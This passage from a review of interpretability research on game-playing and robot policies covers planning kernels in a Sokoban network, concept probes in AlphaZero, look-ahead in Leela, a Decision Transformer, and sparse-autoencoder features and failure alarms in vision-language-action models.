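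The network extends its plan through convolutional weights between channels, called plan extension kernels. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and its target is on square 4. The agent has to push the box right from squares 1, 2 and 3. The first layers of the network activate the "push right" channel at the box, on square 1, and just before the target, on square 3. One kernel copies activation one square to the right and another copies it one square to the left, so both activate the channel at square 2, completing the path. Weaker kernels pass activation to a channel for another direction, which lets a path turn a corner.

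Walls and other obstacles add negative values. The same kernels carry these back along the path and erase it, so an alternative can form. When two paths start from the same square, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger remains. In a level with two equally good routes, the researchers removed the weights between the "down" and "right" channels, and both routes stayed active. When they multiplied the plan extension kernels by 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40-square level, far larger than any it had trained on. This is a single level, but few claims about an agent's internal plan have led to such a specific prediction. The channels and kernels also appeared in four other trained networks.

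The paper goes further and calls the network a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. The network searches for routes but doesn't seem to compare them by reward. Each step in training reduced the agent's reward by 0.1, yet the path channels contain no measure of a route's length. The agent usually takes short routes because their two ends meet first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. Whether this counts as optimisation depends on the definition.

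The channels also revealed that when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the network stores the second push in a separate long-term channel until the first push is over. Bush and colleagues' concept covers only the next push off each square, so their probe had no label for a second one and could not have detected it, however accurate it was.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

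AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, receives its input as a stack of 8 by 8 tables rather than a picture. Each type of piece on each side has its own table, with a 1 on every square that holds such a piece and a 0 elsewhere. Other tables record earlier positions and the state of the game. A gradient search would produce values that no real position has, such as 0.4 for a bishop on one square and a negative number for a pawn on the next. Jitter would not help, because shifting a chess position one square to the left makes it a different position.

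In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes to study AlphaZero's network alone, without the separate program that normally searches through future moves. They defined a concept as any function that gives each position a number. A simple example is the function that returns 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took more complicated concepts, such as king safety and piece mobility, from the evaluation function of the chess program Stockfish, and wrote another 116 themselves.

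Each layer has 16,384 activations, so an unrestricted probe could easily fit chance patterns. For a concept c with numerical values, the researchers therefore minimised

average of (w · z + b − c)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|),

where z is the list of activations and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty drives most weights to zero. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on new ones. As controls, they tried to predict the concepts directly from the input, and random numbers from the activations.

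The researchers repeated this for every layer and for many stages of training. Probes predicted many concepts better from the network's layers than from its input, though seldom perfectly. The concepts developed in a very similar way in a second training run. The researchers also tried to predict the network's value estimate from the concepts. Early in training, the estimate depended mainly on material, the total worth of the pieces on the board. King safety and mobility became important only later.

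These probes show only that the network has made information easier to extract, not that it has added any, because every concept is a function of the position, which the input already contains in full. McGrath and colleagues say that their method measures correlation, not causation. Concepts also overlap. A player with more pieces usually has more possible moves, so a probe for mobility could succeed partly by detecting material. Testing it on positions with equal material would help show whether it detects mobility itself.

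The researchers also tried two methods that don't require choosing concepts in advance. The first, NMF, suits this network because its activations are never negative. It produced factors for every layer, some of them related to the choice of move, but a person still has to look at the factors and decide what they mean. The second method computes how each neuron's activation varies with the pieces on each square. Of the methods here, it comes closest to a picture of what a neuron responds to, and it uses only real positions. Like other methods that rely on real examples, though, it can confuse what a neuron responds to with what usually accompanies it. After castling, a king on g1 usually has a rook beside it on f1, so both would appear in the result even if the neuron responded only to the king.

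### Looking ahead in Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether a chess network considers future moves when it has no search program. They studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, and its attention heads pass information between squares. This version learned by imitating the results of an earlier network's searches rather than by reinforcement learning, so its training data already reflected a great deal of looking ahead.

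In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about the rook's move should affect its choice of the knight move. They guessed that the network would store this information on h4, the target square of the third move (counting both players' moves).

They tested the guess by activation patching, which resembles the replacement of the maze agent's channels with those from another maze. It has three steps:

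1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the correct first move.
2. Run it on a slightly altered position in which another move is best, and save the activations.
3. Run it on the original puzzle again, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with the saved ones.

If the probability of the correct move falls, that square held information the network needed. The researchers chose alterations that changed Leela's move but had little effect on a smaller, weaker version, to exclude those that would affect any network. They used a copy of Leela fine-tuned to take only the current board as input. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), a later paper on the same network, explains that this makes altered positions simpler to generate.

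In layer 10, replacing the activations on the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The altered square and the first move's target square naturally matter too. Among the other 61 squares, the largest effect averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, often passed information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting this single connection to zero lowered the log odds by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles, a far larger effect than removing the head's 4,095 other connections together. The researchers also found heads that link squares a knight, bishop or rook could move between. When they blocked information from leaving the third move's target square in the heads for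 the piece that would land there, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles they tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

Finally, they trained a probe modelled on that attention head. Given the first move's target square t₁, it assigns each square y the score

h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c,

where h is a square's list of activations and the probe learns U, V and c. The square with the highest score was the target of the third move in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights.

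Any one of these results could have another explanation. The square h4 might matter because the network recognises a familiar pattern in which a rook on that file is dangerous, without representing a future move. A probe could succeed for the same reason, and comparison with a random-weight network does not rule this out, because that network has learned no patterns. A probe on the weaker version of Leela would be a better comparison. Pattern recognition is a harder explanation to sustain for the experiment with the heads for different pieces, because the result depended on whether the blocked heads matched the piece that had yet to arrive.

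The results also come from a narrow set of positions. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and the weaker version did not. In 83 per cent of these, the opponent's reply captures the piece that has just moved, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker in the other 17 per cent. The study follows only one line of play, so it does not show whether Leela compares several.

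*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) extends the analysis to puzzles whose solution the network "forgets", which Jenner and colleagues' selection would tend to miss. It repeats their experiments to find out whether look-ahead fails in these puzzles or works normally and is then overridden. The paper's subtitle suggests that learned priors override look-ahead. If so, finding an algorithm inside a network is not enough to predict its behaviour, because other parts of the network may have more influence on the final choice.

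### Concepts without names

Jenner and colleagues found the third move because they knew which move to look for and guessed where the network would store it. They found no similar effect for the opponent's reply and were not certain why. The reply may have been too obvious to matter, or the network may represent it in a way they did not test. Using a probe also requires knowing what to look for, because a probe can only detect a concept that someone has labelled. This is a particular problem for a network that plays better than any person, because some of what it has learned may have no name.

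*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looks for directions in AlphaZero's activations that represent such concepts, without using human labels. It keeps a direction only if another network can learn the concept from it and the concept is new compared with human games. Each concept is represented by a set of chess puzzles instead of a name. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions to see whether they could understand and apply the concepts. This method doesn't require naming a concept before looking for it, but it searches only for sparse linear directions, so it could miss concepts that the network represents in other ways.

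## Transformer policies in games and robots

Leela's network is a transformer with one position for each square of the board. In other transformer policies, one position may hold a patch of a camera image, another a word of an instruction, and another part of the movement a robot is about to make. After the attention heads in each layer, an MLP (a small dense network) processes each position separately.

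A convolutional filter near the input can respond to only a small part of the screen, but an attention head in the first layer can already combine any patch with any word. The activations at an image patch may therefore depend on other patches or words. Cropping a dataset example to that patch, which worked for the CoinRun agent, may remove whatever caused the activations.

Many of these policies were also trained differently from reinforcement-learning agents. The robot policies below learned to imitate recorded demonstrations, so their features are not direct evidence of what reinforcement learning produces.

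### Adding up the parts of a Decision Transformer

Joseph Bloom, in *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023), analysed a very small transformer policy in a grid world. A Decision Transformer learns from recorded episodes to predict the next action, given the observation and the reward-to-go, the reward still to come in that episode. To get good play from the trained model, the user sets a high reward-to-go. Bloom trained his model on episodes that a PPO agent had produced during its own training, so the transformer imitates a reinforcement learner but was not itself trained by reinforcement learning.

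The agent has to reach a green square in a corner and gets a reward of −1 for walking into a wall or a moving obstacle. Bloom's network has one layer with two attention heads, and its only inputs are the current observation and the reward-to-go. He left out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most transformers include, so the final activations are a plain sum of the embedded observation e, the outputs h₀ and h₁ of the two heads, and the output m of the MLP. Each logit is a weighted sum of these activations. Apart from a constant,

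z_forward − z_right = d · e + d · h₀ + d · h₁ + d · m,

where d is the difference between the weights for the two actions. This attribution is exact. Integrated gradients from zero would give the same four numbers, because the gradient is d at every point of the path.

The observation gives each nearby square a code number for the type of object on it and another for its colour. For the square directly ahead, the embedding contributes 0.27 times the type code minus 0.742 times the colour code.

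| Square ahead | Type code | Colour code | Contribution to moving forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

The embedding strongly discourages walking into walls but hardly distinguishes an obstacle from an empty square. The number that encodes an obstacle's type is also three quarters of the number for a goal, which Bloom thinks is why early versions of the model avoided the goal as well as the obstacles.

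The second head, Head 1, makes up for the weak response to obstacles. When the square ahead is empty, this head mostly passes on the reward-to-go, which favours moving forward. When something is ahead, it passes on the observation instead, and a high type code lowers the forward logit. When Bloom replaced the head's output with its average, the agent walked into obstacles even with a high reward-to-go.

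He also gave the agent a reward-to-go of −1, at which it should avoid the goal. Replacing the output of the other head made it enter the goal from above, and replacing the MLP's output made it enter from the left. The agent therefore relied on different components to avoid the goal depending on the direction it came from.

In these experiments, removing Head 1 also changed the MLP's contribution, because the MLP receives the head's output. The term d · h₁ in the sum therefore measures only the head's direct effect.

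Bloom calls the work a proof of concept and says he chose training settings that favoured an interpretable model. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* moves on to a three-layer Decision Transformer that imitates an agent in a memory task. Bloom's *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* continues that analysis.

### An agent that has to guess the rule

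Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Its six-layer transformer first imitated moves from a program, mainly to learn which moves were valid, and then trained with A2C. In the Game of Hidden Rules, the agent puts objects into four buckets, and the game accepts or rejects each move according to a rule it never reveals. The study used two rules, and the correct bucket for every shape differs between them. A circle, for example, belongs in bucket 0 under one rule and in bucket 1 under the other. The trained agent often followed the sensible strategy of trying one rule and switching if the game rejected the move.

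The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations the agent uses to choose its moves. They compared its features with labels such as "chose a circle" and "chose bucket 1". A feature matched a label if the label was true in at least 80 per cent of the decisions where the feature was active. The matching features covered 78.5 per cent of the decisions for each shape, on average, and all of the decisions for the buckets.

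Despite the perfect score for buckets, the bucket features together were a poor guide to the agent's choice. When any of a bucket's features was active, the agent had chosen that bucket only 51.3 per cent of the time. Features that are precise individually can be imprecise as a group. If five features each fire on the same 80 correct decisions and on 20 wrong ones that no other feature fires on, each has a precision of 80 per cent, but together they fire on 80 correct and 100 wrong decisions, a precision of 44 per cent. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that combining features can hide redundancy. Their autoencoder was also trained to predict the agent's logits, which favours features related to the chosen action.

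They interpreted individual features by looking at the 64 decisions that activated each one most strongly. One feature activates when the agent puts a circle into bucket 1 at the start of an episode, and these moves succeed about half the time. The feature seems to mark a guess at one of the rules. A picture of the board alone could not have shown this, because the interpretation depends on when the move happened and how often it succeeded.

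Unlike the Heist autoencoders, this one found features selective for particular objects, but here the input already has a separate symbol for each shape. Tan and colleagues did not change any features to see how the agent would respond. Setting the circle feature to zero before the first move would show whether the agent needs it to make that guess.

### Robot features and the events they accompany

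A vision-language-action (VLA) model controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. It is usually trained first on large amounts of text and images, and then to imitate robot demonstrations. OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, outputs each action as seven symbols, each chosen from 256 possible values. π0.5 has about 3 billion parameters and combines a vision-language backbone with a separate "action expert" that produces a series of continuous movements. Most studies test these policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate.

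Robot movements do not come with words that could name a feature. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) compared internal directions with the model's representations of words, and found some related to the speed and direction of movement. Most later studies label features by what happens in recorded episodes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) looked at the episodes in which a feature was most active and checked whether it switched on at a recognisable event, such as a grasp. This applies the dataset-example method to episodes instead of image patches.

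Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, automated the search for events in four steps:

1. Find the fewest points on the gripper's path such that straight lines between them stay close to the whole path. These points tend to mark moments when the movement changes.
2. Group similar moments within a task, using the camera images, the robot's state and the time since the start. Keep groups that occur in at least half of the episodes.
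3. Rank features by how clearly their activation spikes, rises or falls at these events.
4. Remove the top features one at a time and let the robot attempt the tasks again.

The choice of events doesn't depend on the features, so a feature cannot influence its label. But an object that slips without changing the gripper's path produces no event.

The last step needs care because the autoencoder reproduces activations imperfectly. In one OpenVLA layer, its reconstruction captured 99.9 per cent of the variance, yet replacing the real activations with it reduced success from 68 per cent to zero. The researchers explain that small errors can change which of its 256 values OpenVLA chooses, and that these mistakes accumulate. They therefore kept the real activations and added only the change that removing a feature made to the reconstruction. The table shows the average success rate after removing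 one feature.

| Policy and layer | No change | Feature ranked by events | Randomly chosen feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

For OpenVLA, timing identified features that mattered. Removing features ranked by timing reduced success by 19.2 points, compared with only 4.2 for features chosen for high average activity near the events. But in the action expert, removing almost any highly active feature made the robot fail, whether or not the feature's activity changed at events. In both cases, the features mattered about as much on other tasks as on the tasks used to select them. A label such as "grasp" may therefore correctly describe when a feature is active without explaining much about what the policy uses it for.

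Gentler changes can be more informative. Amplifying one action-expert feature by half made π0.5 lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher, and the model still succeeded in all 30 trials. This feature came from the random sample rather than the event ranking, while another that a ranking had selected raised the bowl by 7.2 cm. When a physical robot was told to approach red or yellow chips, suppressing selected features left its arm farther from the requested chips, but Jin and colleagues could not reliably control which colour it approached.

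### Predicting failure from features

A feature that regularly precedes failure could provide a warning even if nobody knows what the policy uses it for. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, recorded 500 attempts by OpenVLA at ten LIBERO tasks, of which 51.6 per cent succeeded. They trained a sparse autoencoder on OpenVLA's earliest layer and fitted a linear classifier to predict failure from the features. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success, was 0.81 (chance is 0.5). A classifier using the raw activations reached 0.80.

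A warning is useful only while the robot can still recover. To estimate when recovery became unlikely, the researchers restored saved moments from failed attempts and let the policy continue four times from each. Before that point, the AUROC for predicting failure was 0.71. A sensitive alarm caught 88 per cent of failures in time but went off in 64 per cent of successful attempts. A stricter alarm went off in 14 per cent of successful attempts but caught only 33 per cent of failures in time.

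Some of the predictor's success may come from recognising the task. OpenVLA succeeded in 12 per cent of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove and 80 per cent of attempts to put a book in a caddy. Ranking all 500 attempts by their task's failure rate alone gives an AUROC of about 0.70. This is only roughly comparable with the published score, which comes from held-out attempts and covers only part of each. Scoring the predictor within each task would be a fairer test.

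The same problem affects the features that Rogers and colleagues link to failure. For three of the four strongest, the 30 highest-scoring attempts all came from the moka-pot task. Of those 30, 29 failed, but about 26 of every 30 attempts at that task fail anyway. The other, feature 480, is more convincing because its top 30 attempts came from four tasks, and 29 of those attempts failed. In the moka-pot task, it became active when the gripper stalled beside a pot.

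A vision-language model labelled the features by describing video clips in which their activation rose. Another model then predicted each feature's activity in new clips from its description alone. The average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 for descriptions of other features, though one description did worse than chance, at 0.42. Rogers and colleagues treat individual descriptions as hypotheses. They did not intervene on the features, which they treat as markers of an outcome, not its causes.

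Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, tested feature names more strictly. They fixed a list of concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next", and labelled every simulated frame automatically. A feature kept its name only if the concept was true at least 90 per cent of the time when the feature fired in new episodes. For OpenVLA, the new episodes included a task that the researchers had not used to train the autoencoder or choose the names. Some names passed, but none did for the network's own neurons or for an autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of OpenVLA.

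The researchers then held named features at a high value while the policy ran. In OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts, raising the share of such steps from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent. In π0.5, the arm moved the opposite way. Holding the feature for one direction high lowered the share of steps in that direction from 36 to 6 per cent. The feature's name matched the arm's movement during normal operation, but strengthening the feature had the opposite effect. Similarly, a positive attribution does not necessarily mean that strengthening a feature raises the output.

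Ahmed and colleagues' alarm adds up how long each named feature has recently been active and how often it has switched on and off. On π0.5 in simulation, it had an AUROC of 0.991 and raised half as many false alarms as an alarm using all the activations, which had an AUROC of 0.988. On a physical robot, the main alarms did not clearly beat chance, partly because the operator stopped failing attempts within about two seconds.

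Because the alarm is a weighted sum, it can also show which concepts contributed most. If "gripper closing next" is active but "gripper near bowl" is not, the explanation is that the policy closed the gripper too early. However, these explanations named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, so predicting a failure is evidently much easier than explaining it. The researchers blame the limited list of concepts for the poor explanations.

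*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sorts features by whether they accompany failure or success, and *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) monitors π0.5 with linear probes. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues used linear probes to read the robot's state and actions from all four policies they tested.

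### An object or its usual place

CoinRun's coin always lay beside a wall, and robot demonstrations have a similar flaw. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) point out in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that every learned feature combines an object with its location in training. Steering a feature for a bowl therefore cannot show whether the policy represents the bowl or the place where the bowl usually sits.

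Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations during one task and inserted them during another. The robot followed the recorded task's path in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes, which they take as evidence that the policy replays movements tied to fixed coordinates. But they replaced the activations for every part of the action in the last two layers of the action expert, so the current scene could hardly affect the movement. The old path was likely to reappear whatever the earlier layers represented. Moving the object without inserting activations is a cleaner test. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which π0.5's success rate, normally above 90 per cent, was at most 38 per cent after small changes in position.

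### Optimised images and broad pretraining

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published optimised images for a transformer policy, although the necessary methods exist for image models. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) adapts gradient-based feature visualisation to vision transformers, and *SALVE* optimises images for the features of a sparse autoencoder. For a robot policy, one could keep the instruction and the position of the arm fixed and optimise only the camera image. It would make sense to start with features in the backbone, which was trained on varied images before any robot data. If the images optimised for these features were clear, while those for a similar policy trained only on a few robot scenes were not, that would support the CoinRun researchers' explanation for their failure.

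The diversity hypothesis also predicts that broad pretraining should produce more interpretable features, but the evidence is mixed. Swann and colleagues found that most features of π0.5 and OpenVLA responded to memorised sequences from particular demonstrations. Fine-tuning on small datasets increased this memorisation. Features were more general after training on DROID, a larger and more varied dataset, or when a method protected the backbone from changes during fine-tuning. This fits the hypothesis, but Swann and colleagues call a feature general partly because it is active in many different episodes, so their result shows how widely features apply more than how easily people understand them. Under their definition, a memorised feature can also be interpretable.

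Ahmed and colleagues dispute how common memorised features are. Swann and colleagues classed at most one feature in ten as general, which Ahmed and colleagues attribute to averaging the activations of all positions in a frame before training the autoencoder. Their own autoencoders treat each position separately and yield many features whose names still fit in new episodes. Both findings could be true, since a large set of features can contain many general ones and still consist mostly of memorised ones. Applying both autoencoders to the same policy and classifying all their features by the same rule would help settle the dispute.

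The two game-playing transformers had no broad pretraining, yet both had some interpretable parts. Bloom attributed some of what he could not understand to a lack of diversity in his grid world, where the goal was always the same colour and in the same corner. Tan and colleagues' agent encountered only two rules, yet one of its features seemed to represent a guess at one of them. None of these studies isolates the effect of pretraining. Ahmed and colleagues' comparison with an untrained copy of OpenVLA shows that training matters, but it does not separate the effect of pretraining from that of the robot demonstrations. Doing so would require training the same network on the same demonstrations with and without pretraining, then having people label the features without knowing which version they came from.
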